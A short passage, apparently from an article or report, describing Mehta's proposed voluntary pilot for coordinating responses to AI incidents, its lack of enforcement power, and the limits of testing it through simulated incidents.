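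The scheme is still a proposal for a voluntary pilot. Mehta suggests two US agencies for the coordinating role, but neither has the power to enforce the controls or demand incident reports from developers. Mehta would first try the scheme in simulated incidents, which could test whether warnings reach the right people in time. The simulations could not establish how much isolation or testing is enough, because AI has no long record of losses from which to set these buffers.
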